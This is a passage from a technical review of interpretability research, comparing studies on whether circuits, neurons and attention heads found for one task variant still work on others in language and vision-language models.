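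Separate groups are useful only if their circuits behave differently. For four of the seven pairs, each group's circuit clearly worked on one variant and not the other, and a fifth pair showed the same pattern more weakly. Random groups also produced this pattern for two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping, so it mainly detects differences that are already large.

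Rai and colleagues also had to set the number of groups themselves when they worked within one task, because the automatic rule typically made ten groups where there were only two or three variants. A researcher who doesn't know how many mechanisms to expect couldn't set the number this way. It is also unclear how to assign a new prompt to a group, or what to do with a group that has no obvious interpretation. If the attribution scores don't reflect what the model uses, the groups will be wrong too.

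### Changing only the words

Makou and colleagues used one copying task with a fixed prompt format and changed only how common the words were. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word and ten other words, then repeats the first five, and the model has to predict the target. They divided the words into four bands by frequency in the models' training text, matched the bands for word length, and added a control condition that drew words from all four.

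The circuits were found with ACDC, a method that tests connections one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output. Three searches per condition in each of five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, produced 75 circuits.

The circuits for different bands looked different, especially in larger models. Of all the connections the searches found, 65.5% appeared in every condition in the smallest model, compared with 15.4% in the largest. Without further tests, this could easily be mistaken for evidence that large models have special circuitry for rare words.

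However, repeating the search within one word-frequency band changed the circuit almost as much as switching bands did. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the same band had an average overlap of 0.385, compared with 0.366 for circuits from different bands. The difference is statistically reliable, but most of the variation is unrelated to word frequency.

Each band's circuit also mostly worked on words from the other bands. In Pythia-1.4B, the connections common to all five conditions gave the right word only 12% of the time. Adding connections from one band's circuit raised accuracy by 75.6 points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the circuit's own band.

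(Makou and colleagues describe the added connections as those unique to one band. But in all five models the gain equals the whole gap between the common core and the full circuit, and their own breakdown shows that connections unique to one band add almost nothing. The test therefore seems to have added everything outside the core.)

A looser core, made up of connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions, closed at least 99% of the performance gap between the strict core and the full circuit in every model above 70 million parameters. The smallest model did too poorly on the task for a stable estimate.

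Makou and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on the circuits, patching the internal state at the end of a prompt from one band into a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output followed the patched state at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band. So the state that carries the answer seems to be interchangeable between rare and common words, though the model reached its answer in later layers when the words were rare.

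A small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 accuracy points remained for a circuit's own band. When the replacement values were zeros, the advantage shrank to about one point or less, but the three largest models also lost nearly all of their performance. With averages instead, the advantage grew to almost 7 points in two of the models, but it varied too much to be significant. These checks don't rule out a little specialization.

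### Whether the tests would detect two mechanisms

The near-total transfer would mean little if the same tests never found a difference. Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determines whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and give an answer it memorized in training. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating attention heads in the later layers impaired only copying, and ablating MLP blocks there impaired only the memorized answers. These ablations established, before any circuit search, that the two rules depended on different components.

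The same analysis then gave a very different result for these six models:

| Circuits compared | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Share of the gain that transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency, five Pythia models | 0.39 to 0.80 | 0.37 to 0.76 | 81% to 97% |
| Two rules, six small models | 0.79 | 0.21 | −6% |

The negative number means connections specific to one rule slightly hurt performance on the other. The tests can therefore detect two mechanisms when they are this clearly separated. Makou and colleagues acknowledge that the tests might miss a subtler mixture in a model trained on ordinary text.

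A repeat of the main analysis tested subject–verb agreement with six-token template prompts, which are much simpler than natural sentences. The models had to choose "is" or "are" when a nearer noun had the opposite number from the subject. Between 94% and 99% of the gain transferred across the three bands that could be matched for word length. The looser core recovered essentially all of the circuits' accuracy in all five models, including the smallest. Only Pythia-410M had a statistically significant advantage (1.9 points) on the circuit's own band.

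These results cover one model family, two simple tasks and one kind of variation. The copying test could reliably detect only own-band advantages above about 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. The search kept each connection at every token position or at none, so if rare and common words used the same connection at different positions, their circuits would wrongly look interchangeable. Position was what mattered in the DoubleIO experiments. The study didn't look inside components, where Li and Subramani found far less in common between prompts.

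### Two ways of scoring a circuit

Whether a circuit seems to work also depends on which connections the researcher leaves active. *Edge-level* scoring keeps only the connections that the search selected. *Source-level* scoring keeps every outgoing connection from any component with at least one selected connection. If the search selects the connection from head A to head B, source-level scoring also lets A send its normal output to every other component that reads from it.

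Switching from edge-level to source-level scoring raised the accuracy of the strict core, a deliberately incomplete circuit, by 85 points in Pythia-1.4B (from 12% to about 97%) and by 22 points in Pythia-70M. The full circuits in Pythia-1.4B already had about 88% accuracy at the edge level, so they could gain at most about 12 points.

The inflated score is still a problem for transfer tests, because the extra connections may be what makes a circuit work on a new task. Researchers who define a circuit as a set of heads, as Lan and colleagues did for number sequences, usually keep all of those heads' outgoing connections. Makou and colleagues recommend treating source-level results as an upper limit.

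### Why the two studies can both be right

Makou and colleagues changed the words but kept the rule and the layout the same, so there was no obvious reason for the model's computation to change. Rai and colleagues changed things that could affect the computation, such as how many people the model had to track or where in the list it had to look. When Rai and colleagues tested continuing a repeated sequence, the task closest to Makou and colleagues' copying task, the circuits transferred both ways in all nine pairs.

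The discovery method doesn't explain the difference either. Makou and colleagues also tried EAP-IG, the method Rai and colleagues used, and it selected largely different connections than ACDC did. The resulting circuits still had no consistent advantage on their own bands.

Both studies reached their conclusions by running each circuit on the other variant's prompts. Comparing diagrams of the circuits would have been misleading. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from different frequency bands largely work on each other's words, and their average overlap is 0.37. In the other study, the seven pairs in which neither circuit worked on the other's prompts had overlaps of 0.30 to 0.48. The studies used different models and circuit sizes, but their results show that no fixed level of overlap separates one shared mechanism from two different ones.

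A comparison within Rai and colleagues' study supports the same conclusion. Two circuits found from separate halves of the same variant's prompts had an overlap of 0.58. The median overlap was 0.54 for variants that transferred both ways and 0.55 for those that transferred one way.

One-way transfer is harder to interpret in both studies. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common ones, but circuits found on more common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. This might well count as one-way transfer under Rai and colleagues' criterion. Makou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to circuit size, since the circuits for rare words contained more connections. In the agreement task, where the rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. Size can't explain the one-way results in Rai and colleagues'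 study, because all circuits there had the same share of connections, but differences in circuit quality might explain some of them.

### How many circuits can explain one task

Unlike Makou and colleagues, whose searches happened to give different circuits, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for different circuits deliberately in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They trained a search to find a small set of connections that does a task with everything else set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections. For the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, this produced circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Both gave the right name every time, and they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of those in either circuit. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46.

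The 20 searches produced circuits with an average accuracy of 99.6%, but only 11 connections were common to all of them, out of 7,382 that appeared in at least one. Without the penalty, 20 searches that differed only in their random starting points still produced circuits with just 20 connections in common. Pairs of circuits for the other tasks, including grammar and Python documentation, overlapped by 5% to 11%.

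Part of the reason is that choosing between two names is an easy requirement. Chen and colleagues ran another search method, edge pruning, with two goals. The lowest overlap between two runs was 0.064 when the circuit only had to pick the right name, and 0.340 when it had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. The stricter requirement therefore rules out many alternative circuits, but not all.

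A circuit can also get the right answer in a way that the full model doesn't. Chen and colleagues found a circuit of three connections that chooses the right name 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input to the first MLP block, then to head 10.7, then to the output. Head 10.7 is the copy suppression head, which makes the right name less likely in the full model.

A likely explanation is that nothing in this tiny circuit directs the head's attention to particular words, so the head spreads its attention over the whole prompt and suppresses each word in proportion to how often it occurs. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so "John" would be suppressed more and the circuit would favor "Mary". If so, the circuit is sufficient for the task but reveals little about how GPT-2 small normally does it.

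Chen and colleagues also removed these connections from the full model. Accuracy stayed at 99.8% or higher when they removed any one connection and fell to about 31% when they removed any two. Both results are hard to reconcile with earlier findings about head 10.7 and the first MLP block.

Different circuits for one task aren't always interchangeable. Mahale (*Explanation Multiplicity*, 2026) searched for the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small under thousands of combinations of published settings, such as the ablation method and the scoring metric. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections, and their behavior agreed barely more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement). The most common description placed the behavior mainly in early layers, and the next most common placed it in late layers.

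Mahale presents this as an answer to the idea that different searches merely sample equivalent circuits. But a third of the circuits had only ten connections, and circuits that small may not do the task well. In models above 70 million parameters, all the circuits that Makou and colleagues compared kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy on their own band. Their result supports interchangeability among circuits that work, but it is little evidence about circuits chosen without that requirement.

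In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested individual neurons using two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* where the intermediate answer is "Simba" and the final answer is "Scar". Patching 12 selected neurons made three small models prefer the intermediate answer on 28 of 32 questions. In 17 of those 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do this alone. The effect carried over to rephrased questions but was much weaker on other questions.

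Yavuz also describes 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that passed a transfer test but showed no sign of carrying information about any particular capital city. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right capital by 27%, and by 24% on ten new questions, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But the 12 neurons had nearly the same activity whatever the country, and replacing their values with those from a different capital question changed almost nothing. The model needed their constant output, so testing only with zeros would have made them look like a capital city mechanism that generalizes.

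## Arithmetic and grammar circuits on new formats and sentences

An addition circuit is a good candidate for carrying over to new formats. Addition was the exception in Li and Subramani's specificity tests, because its components mattered far more for addition than for other tasks. The rule for adding also stays the same however the numbers are written. Language models that can solve "2 + 5" often fail on "two plus five", so researchers can check whether a model stops using the circuit on the problems it gets wrong.

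### Sums in digits and in words

To do this, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, gave 2,000 problems to 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Each problem adds or subtracts two or three numbers, and each comes in four formats: digits ("44 + 22 =") and English, Spanish or Italian words ("forty-four plus twenty-two equals"). They measured how much a model uses its circuit for digits as follows:

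1. Run the model on a problem and on a twin with the signs flipped, such as "44 + 22 =" and "44 − 22 =", and record its answer to each.
2. Measure how strongly the model prefers its first answer to its second, on a scale where the original problem scores 1 and the flipped one scores 0.
3. Use attribution to estimate how much each MLP neuron contributes to that preference at the last token of the prompt.
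4. Average the estimates over the problems in digits. The top 1% of neurons form the *numeric circuit*.
5. For a problem in words, add up the estimates for the neurons in the numeric circuit. The total is the problem's *loading*.

The method never uses the right answer, because models get most of the word problems wrong. A search based on the right answer would find neurons that could have produced it rather than the ones the model used.

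| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the numeric circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 |

An overlap of 0.145 means the English and numeric circuits share about a quarter of their neurons. That is low, but two random sets of this size would have an overlap of only about 0.005. Models with more overlap tended to be more accurate in English (a correlation of 0.75) and Spanish (0.58). The correlation for Italian, 0.47, was not significant with only 13 models.

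Loading also predicted which individual problems a model would solve, but it predicted failure more reliably than success. Accuracy was close to zero when loading was low, whereas high loading meant only that the model was more likely to be right.

One possible reason is that the numeric circuit includes only MLP neurons at the last token. The model first has to represent the number words correctly, and attention heads have to move the numbers to that token. If either step fails, the neurons could work as usual but add the wrong numbers.

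Loading measures how much a model uses the circuit. De Varda and colleagues also tested the circuit by patching. While a model read the flipped problem, they set the circuit's neurons to their values from the original problem, then measured how far the model's preference moved back toward its original answer. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, the model was more likely to have solved the problem when this shift was larger. The correlation was much weaker when they patched random neurons. They did not ablate the circuit to see whether models could manage without it.

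Hard problems might lower both loading and accuracy, which would produce the same pattern. But in Llama-3.1-8B, loading still predicted accuracy after de Varda and colleagues controlled for the model's uncertainty about its next token. Loading explained about as much of the variation in accuracy as uncertainty did in English (11.0% vs. 11.9%), but much less in Spanish (5.3% vs. 20.4%).

The choice of problems used to find the circuit also matters. With problems written in digits that Llama-3.1-8B had solved, loading correlated with accuracy on word problems at 0.30 to 0.38. With problems it had got wrong, the correlations were only −0.05 to 0.11. This is evidence that the circuit does more than help write a number, since the model writes a number whether or not the answer is right. The comparison is slightly uneven because there were 1,600 solved problems and only 400 failed ones.

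De Varda and colleagues conclude that when the circuit does not carry over to a new format, neither does the skill. They show that the formats share neurons but acknowledge that they can't tell what those neurons compute, so the neurons may play different roles in different formats.

### Addition with numbers of different lengths

Even when all the sums are in digits, the important connections depend on how long the numbers are. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, proposed a measure of how much a model's circuit changes between the subtasks of one task. Instead of deciding which connections belong to the circuit, Sun gives every connection e a score, which is the average change in the model's error when that connection is ablated:

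c(e) = average of [error without e − error of the full model]

Two subtasks, s and s′, have similar circuits if they rank the connections in a similar order. Sun measures this with a rank correlation, ρ, which is 1 when the orders are identical. A model is *ε-circuit stable* if

average of ρ(c for s, c for s′) > ε

for pairs of subtasks drawn at random, under every way of dividing up the task that the researcher considers.

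Sun applied this to Gemma 2 2B adding two numbers of one to eight digits each, which gives 64 combinations of lengths. Linking combinations whose circuits correlated at 0.6 or more produced roughly five families:

- both numbers have the same length
- the lengths differ by one digit
- the first number is longer
- the second number is longer
- the second number has a single digit

With a threshold of 0.4, all 64 combinations fell into one family, which suggests that they share some important components.

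The model's accuracy varied in similar ways. Swapping the two numbers sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20%, and the model tended to do better with the longer number first. Sun takes this as a sign that the model has not learned that order doesn't affect the sum. The evidence is correlational, and Sun grants that two different circuits could carry out the same procedure.

A circuit should sometimes change with the format. Sun also tested Phi-1.5, a Microsoft model, on logical expressions with and without parentheses. In expressions that use only "not", adding parentheses can't change the answer, but the model's circuits differed significantly and its accuracy fell by 40%. In expressions with both "not" and "and", parentheses can change the order of evaluation, so a good model should handle the two versions differently. The circuits also differed in this case, but accuracy was much less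 affected.

### Sums that aren't written as sums

The studies of word problems and number lengths both use prompts that explicitly ask for a calculation. A harder test is whether the same parts of the model are active when ordinary text happens to require one. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025, Transformer Circuits Thread) studies this in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku by breaking the model's activity down into features and tracing how they affect each other.

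In a review of that work, ht0324 describes a feature that is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, as in 36 + 59. It promotes answers ending in 5, much like one entry in a memorized addition table. The feature is also active when the model works out the year in a citation or fills in a spreadsheet value. Such text can require addition without stating it. For example, a journal's starting year and volume number together determine when that volume came out.

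This transfer is broader than transfer from digits to words, since nothing in the text looks like an addition problem. But the examples don't show how many hidden sums the feature helps with, or how often the model uses another method.

### A circuit for subject–verb agreement

Language models seem to use largely separate circuits for grammar and arithmetic. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) compared the two in five models and found limited transfer even between analyzing the structure of a sentence and analyzing the structure of an arithmetic expression.

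The most detailed recent transfer tests of a grammar circuit concern subject–verb agreement. In "The guard near the doctors", the next verb has to agree with "guard", although "doctors" is closer. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) used 400 pairs of such sentences to find a circuit in Pythia-1B. The sentences in each pair differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural.

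Yao and colleagues first tested every attention head at the last token, and head 13.7 stood out. They then ranked MLP neurons by relevance patching, added a few that another method had picked out, and removed those that made little difference. The result was one head and 18 neurons:

1. Ten neurons at the subject respond strongly to plural nouns and hardly at all to singular ones.
2. Head 13.7 carries this information to the end of the prompt.
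3. Eight neurons there adjust the scores of the verbs. Three support the right form, and five work against it.

Yao and colleagues deliberately left the circuit incomplete. They omitted a weaker second head, and they excluded the first MLP block because ablating it harmed the model's predictions so much.

They scored the circuit using the *agreement gap*, G, which is the log probability of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one. Necessity is the share of the gap that disappears when they ablate the circuit. For sufficiency, they give the circuit the values it has on the sentence with the opposite subject and measure how far the model moves toward the other verb form:

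sufficiency = (G before − G after) / (G before − G for the opposite sentence)

On the discovery task, the gap was 3.48 before the swap, −2.29 after it, and −3.48 for the opposite sentence. The swap therefore shifted the gap by 5.77, which is 83% of the 6.96 difference between the two sentences.

| Type of sentence | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase (discovery task) | The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
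| Subject relative clause | The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing in between | The guard | 67% | 78% |
| From Wikipedia | The origins of Imagism | 73% | 82% |

The circuit transfers well to the new templates. It also had 82% sufficiency with new subjects and 85% with new verbs. This fits Makou and colleagues' finding that agreement circuits mostly transfer between common and rare words.

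The Wikipedia result is encouraging but narrower than it sounds. Yao and colleagues selected 80 sentences, cut each one off after the verb, and changed past-tense verbs to the present. The sentences use new vocabulary but mostly keep the structure of the discovery task. All 80 begin with "The", and nearly all have a prepositional phrase after the subject.

### Where the agreement circuit falls short

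Yao and colleagues also patched the circuit's values from one template into another. Patching values from the other three templates into the simplest one, "The guard", worked well, with a sufficiency of 85% to 93%, but patching in the other direction reached only 53% to 59%.

A likely reason is that "guard" is both the subject and the last token in the simplest template, so the model doesn't have to carry the subject's number to a later position. The circuit's values in that template may therefore lack something needed for longer sentences. Yao and colleagues attribute the template's lower scores to its different structure, but did not test this.

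They then altered the original template in six ways. With an extra adjective, an opening phrase or a longer phrase before the verb, sufficiency stayed between 81% and 88%. With an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", sufficiency fell to 42%, and the model still slightly preferred the original verb form after the swap.

The full model handled the adverb well, with a slightly larger agreement gap than on the original sentences, so it must be using components outside the circuit. Yao and colleagues suggest that the neurons at the end of the circuit may work only directly after a noun phrase. But sufficiency was 80% on object relative clauses such as "The guard that the doctor liked", which end in a verb, so the problem may be specific to adverbs.

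The circuit also describes only the end of training. Pythia-1B learned agreement within the first 2% of its training, when two heads in the last layer did most of what head 13.7 did later. The leading head changed in six of ten training runs of Pythia-410M. As with the heads that Tigges and colleagues followed, the location of the behavior could change while the behavior stayed stable.

### Circuits for living and nonliving things

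Agreement is a choice between two forms of one verb. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) instead studied a choice that depends on meaning. "The bridge was inspected by the" should continue with a person, such as "engineer", while "The bridge was flooded by the" should continue with a thing, such as "storm".

Punzo and colleagues ran EAP-IG on pairs of such prompts in four models. They compared the average logit of several hundred nouns for people with that of several hundred nouns for things, instead of scoring one right answer. The models favored the right kind of noun on both prompts in only 45% to 50% of pairs, compared with 25% by chance, and the researchers used only those pairs. For each model, they kept the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

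They then ran the circuits on three new tasks:

- **New sentences.** The prompts come from BLiMP, a set of grammar tests, and include "Amanda was respected by some". The possible answers are the same nouns as before.
- **New answers.** The prompts are the original ones without the final "the", and the answers are names of people or names of places, organizations, products and works.
- **Both.** The prompts come from BLiMP and the answers are names.

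These are the accuracies, with the full model's first and the circuit's second:

| Model | New sentences | New answers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 85%, 95% | 100%, 69% | 86%, 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 89%, 91% | 100%, 89% | 94%, 17% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 92%, 70% | 100%, 83% | 84%, 47% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 84%, 33% | 100%, 79% | 94%, 52% |

(The full models score 100% on new answers because Punzo and colleagues kept only the pairs they got right.)

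On new sentences, the circuits worked well in GPT-2 and Llama, less well in Gemma, and badly in Qwen. Punzo and colleagues suggest that Qwen's circuit may be more fragile because it is the smallest, with 1.74% of the model's connections compared with 7% to 13% in the others. Size can't be the full explanation, because Qwen's circuit had the highest accuracy of the four when both the sentences and the answers changed.

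GPT-2's drop from 95% to 5% on that part of BLiMP could partly be a change in the circuit's overall preference, rather than the loss of an ability to tell the sentences apart. The right continuation there is always a living thing, so a circuit that favored people regardless of the sentence would get everything right, and one with the opposite bias would get everything wrong.

The faithfulness scores don't help settle this. Punzo and colleagues list the same scores for both BLiMP tasks as for the discovery task, and their formula needs matched pairs, which these prompts lack.

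The test with new answers is more informative because it keeps the matched pairs. Faithfulness was 0.91 in Llama and 0.79 in Gemma, but 0.60 in Qwen and 0.53 in GPT-2. When Punzo and colleagues searched for new circuits on this task, the best got 92% to 96% right. New circuits of the same size as the originals overlapped with the originals by 0.39 to 0.68. The models therefore seem to use many of the same connections for nouns and names, plus others that the first search missed.

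The role of the shared connections is less certain. The highest-scoring ones include the connection from the input to the first MLP block, which is important in many unrelated tasks. Removing the top 20 connections nearly eliminated the behavior, while removing random ones did not. However, Punzo and colleagues did not compare this with removing another task's circuit.

### Whether the circuit or the model failed

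When sums are written in words, the full model usually fails too. De Varda and colleagues' result therefore doesn't rule out that the numeric circuit is a good description of how the model adds, because the model often doesn't use that circuit when it gets these sums wrong. The full model still does well with the adverb and on the hardest animacy test, so in those cases the description leaves out something the model uses.

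The animacy circuits did best when either the sentences or the possible answers stayed the same. The agreement circuit kept working when the sentence structure, subjects and verbs changed, but the answer was always a singular or plural verb. None of its tests changed the kind of answer as much as replacing common nouns with names did. In arithmetic, circuits didn't always carry over even when the digits and the correct answer stayed the same, since the ranking of connections in Gemma 2 2B changed when the longer number came second.

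The agreement circuit also had an easier test. Yao and colleagues changed the output of a few neurons and one head in that circuit, and every later component could respond to the change. Punzo and colleagues tested the animacy circuits by changing only the selected connections. Makou and colleagues had found that scores can rise sharply when a circuit's components can send their output to all later components. The agreement circuit's higher scores are therefore weak evidence that it is more general than the animacy circuits.

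## Image description and grounding in vision-language models

Switching from text to a photograph changes the format more than rewriting "44 + 22" as "forty-four plus twenty-two". With models that accept images, researchers can test whether components found with one kind of picture or question still matter with another, and whether a model handles a task the same way in pictures as in words.

Most vision-language models have three parts. An image encoder cuts the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a vector. An adapter, often just one or two layers, converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for its tokens. The language model processes the resulting *image tokens* in the same sequence as the prompt text, so its attention heads can move information from the picture to later words.

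### Neurons found through captions

Captioning is a natural discovery task because a caption names what the picture shows. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) used captioning to study a model that connects GPT-J, a language model trained only on text, to an image encoder trained only on images. The connection is a single linear layer trained on captions.

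The output of that layer did not resemble words related to the picture. The tokens closest to it matched the picture no better than the tokens closest to random vectors did. Schwettmann and colleagues therefore looked inside GPT-J for neurons that turn visual information into words:

1. Give the model a picture followed by "A picture of", and take the first noun in its caption, such as "horse".
2. Score each MLP neuron by z · ∂y/∂z, where z is the neuron's activity at an image token and y is the noun's logit. This roughly estimates how far the logit would fall without the neuron.
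3. For the 100 neurons with the highest scores, read off the words that each neuron's output weights promote.

One neuron was active on horses in photographs and promoted words such as "horses", "racing" and "ponies". About half of the high-scoring neurons promoted mostly recognizable words. On pictures of 12 kinds of object, the neurons' activity outlined the object better than that of random neurons from the same layers.

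Ablating the 6,400 highest-scoring neurons for a picture, about 1.4% of GPT-J's total, lowered the noun's probability by 80% on average. Ablating 6,400 random neurons from the same layers hardly changed it. Many captions stayed fluent but described something else. Ablating 100 neurons changed "a dog with a cat" to "a lion and a zebra", and ablating 50 changed "a man surfing on a wave" to "a man in a kayak on a lake".

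Schwettmann and colleagues chose a new set of neurons for each picture, so these ablations show only that the neurons matter for the caption used to find them. They tested no other task, although *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, which introduced this way of connecting an image encoder to a language model, reports that such models can also answer questions about images. GPT-J's weights also stayed fixed when it was adapted to process images, so the neurons must already have had some role in text, but the ablations don't show whether they have the same role in captioning. *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers* (2023) likewise used nouns in captions to find neurons in LLaVA, a more typical vision-language model.

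### Caption neurons on other tasks

Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, tested whether neurons that matter for captions matter for anything else. They used 12,000 photographs with annotations for four tasks, so that the tasks differed in their instructions but not in the kind of image:

- answering a question about the photograph
- transcribing the text inside a marked box
- writing a caption
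- judging whether a given caption fits, yes or no, in order to rank 50 candidates

For each task, the study first identified the 25 to 30 attention heads that mattered most. It then ranked MLP neurons by how much less each one promoted the right answer when those heads were disabled. Masking the top 1% of neurons for captioning lowered caption scores by 20% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 25% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while masking random neurons lowered them by 2% to 3%.

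Next, they grouped the neurons by which tasks' lists included them and masked one group at a time. These are the relative drops in performance, in percent, with LLaVA first and Qwen second; negative numbers are improvements.

| Neurons masked | Questions | Reading text | Captions | Caption matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the caption list only | 0.5, 2.4 | −2.0, −3.8 | 6.2, 7.4 | −0.2, 0.1 |
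| On the question list only | 5.9, 14.8 | 1.5, 1.9 | 1.5, 2.1 | 1.3, 0.6 |
| On the caption, question and text lists | 1.4, 4.8 | 3.1, 3.8 | 14.3, 16.1 | not reported |
| On all four lists | 1.4, 4.1 | 0.2, 3.9 | 3.9, 5.3 | 1.2, 1.0 |

Removing the neurons that were only on the caption list had little effect on the other tasks and slightly improved text reading. The group that mattered most for captions was also on the lists for questions and text reading. Neurons on all four lists had small effects, but there may be few of them, since most selected neurons were on only one list. This pattern fits Li and Subramani's finding that neurons are much more task-specific than whole heads or MLP blocks.

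Captions depend on neurons for reading text, but the photographs all had writing in them. When Wang, Hu and Jiang removed the writing, the most important group for captions became the neurons shared only with question answering. So the neurons a caption depends on can change with the content of the picture, even when the instruction stays the same.

The last column is relevant to *hallucination*, where a model describes objects that aren't in the picture. If neurons can matter for writing captions but not for judging them, a researcher who traces false objects in captions to certain neurons can't assume those neurons also affect yes-or-no answers. The evidence is limited because caption matching was hard to disrupt. Even masking the top 1% of neurons for that task lowered the score by only 7.4% in LLaVA and 5.4% in Qwen.

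### Gaze heads in comic strips

Findings about attention heads seem to carry over better than findings about caption neurons. In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) searched for heads that attend to whatever part of a picture the model is describing. They used comic strips because the panels make it clear which part that should be.

They gave Qwen3-VL-8B strips of six panels and asked what was happening in each panel in turn. For every head, they measured the attention from the last token of the prompt to each panel's image tokens. A head's *gaze score* is

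gaze score = (A₁₁ + A₂₂ + … + A₆₆) / 6

where A₁₁ is its attention to panel 1 when the question is about panel 1, and so on, averaged over 500 strips. To score highly, a head has to attend strongly to the picture and also shift its attention when the question changes. Gandikota and Bau called the top 100 of the model's 1,152 heads *gaze heads*. Most are in layers 20 to 28.

When the model described a whole strip without being asked about particular panels, the attention of these heads moved from panel to panel along with the text. To test whether the heads affect what the model writes, Gandikota and Bau forced all of the heads' image attention onto one panel. They did this on 500 new strips, targeting each panel in turn, and used a separate model, Claude Sonnet, to judge which panel each answer described.

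| Heads redirected | Answers that described the target panel |
|---|---|
| 100 gaze heads | 83.1% |
| 100 other heads from layers 20 to 35 | 14.6% |
| All 1,152 heads | 0.9% |
| (Chance) | 16.7% |

The question was about the main action in the whole strip, so the intervention had to override the model's usual answer. When the question was instead about "this panel", without specifying which one, the intervention succeeded 79.4% of the time. The original wording of the first question worked best, and success rates ranged from 64.7% to 83.1% across all five wordings Gandikota and Bau tried. Redirecting all the heads made the output unintelligible.

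Gandikota and Bau also changed the target every 50 tokens during a longer description. The model kept numbering the panels 1, 2, 3, but the content mostly followed the new order (correlation of 0.87).

The comparison depends on which heads serve as controls. When Gandikota and Bau drew the control heads from all those below the median instead of from nearby layers, redirecting them worked 38.6% of the time, well above chance. The gaze heads are still far more effective, but other heads can also direct the answer. The experiment shows that redirecting the gaze heads is enough to change the answer, but not that the model needs them to describe a panel.

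### A direction for one panel order

Another intervention in the same study transferred much less well. Gandikota and Bau put a random letter on each panel of a comic and asked the model for the letter on a given panel, such as the second. They then repeated the question with an instruction to read the comic in reverse. They averaged the difference between the model's internal states in the two cases to get a "read in reverse" direction.

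Adding this direction at a single layer between 20 and 28 made the model count panels from the right. It had the same effect on strips of three or four panels. When the direction was added at all of those layers during free description, 65% of the descriptions began with the last panel. So the direction carried over to strips of new lengths and, less reliably, to a new task.

The result for reverse reading order did not carry over to other orders. Six panels can be read in 720 orders, and Gandikota and Bau built a direction for each in the same way. The direction for reverse order succeeded 91.3% of the time, while the other 719 reached only about 40%. Yet the model followed all 720 orders perfectly when the prompt spelled them out. Someone who had tested only reverse order might have concluded that the model represents any reading order as a direction. Gandikota and Bau suggest that it instead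 handles other orders step by step, by attending back to the instruction after each panel.

### Gaze heads in photographs and other models

Photographs have no panels, so Gandikota and Bau redirected the same 100 attention heads to the area around a chosen object and asked the model to name the main object in that part of the image. It named the chosen object 76.5% of the time, compared with 25.9% when they redirected other heads. Even with the smallest objects excluded, the rate was lower for small objects (61.7%) than for large ones (80.3%).

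This is a good transfer test because Gandikota and Bau kept the attention heads they had identified on comic strips and changed both the pictures and the question. The model still has to describe one place in an image, though. Gandikota and Bau leave open whether the heads also matter for spatial reasoning or hallucination.

They then repeated the whole search in nine other models, choosing the number of heads that worked best in each:

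| Model | Gaze heads redirected | Success, gaze heads | Success, other heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 10 | 68.6% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 75 | 72.9% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 500 | 70.2% | 12.0% |
| Ovis1.5-8B | 100 | 68.7% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90 | 66.2% | 0.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 140 | 62.7% | 31.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 160 | 39.0% | 13.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 100 | 35.3% | 26.7% |
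| Bunny-3B | 10 | 8.3% | 0.0% |

The method found effective heads in the Qwen, Ovis and InternVL models, but none as effective in the LLaVA models or Bunny. Redirecting gaze heads had some effect in LLaVA-1.5, but in LLaVA-NeXT it worked little better than redirecting other heads, and in Bunny it never reached chance.

Gandikota and Bau tentatively suggest that gaze heads form only if developers train the image encoder together with the language model. The developers of the LLaVA models and Bunny left the encoder unchanged. Bunny and Ovis use the same type of encoder, and only Ovis's developers trained it further. But the two also have different language models, and the LLaVA models process images at lower resolution, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

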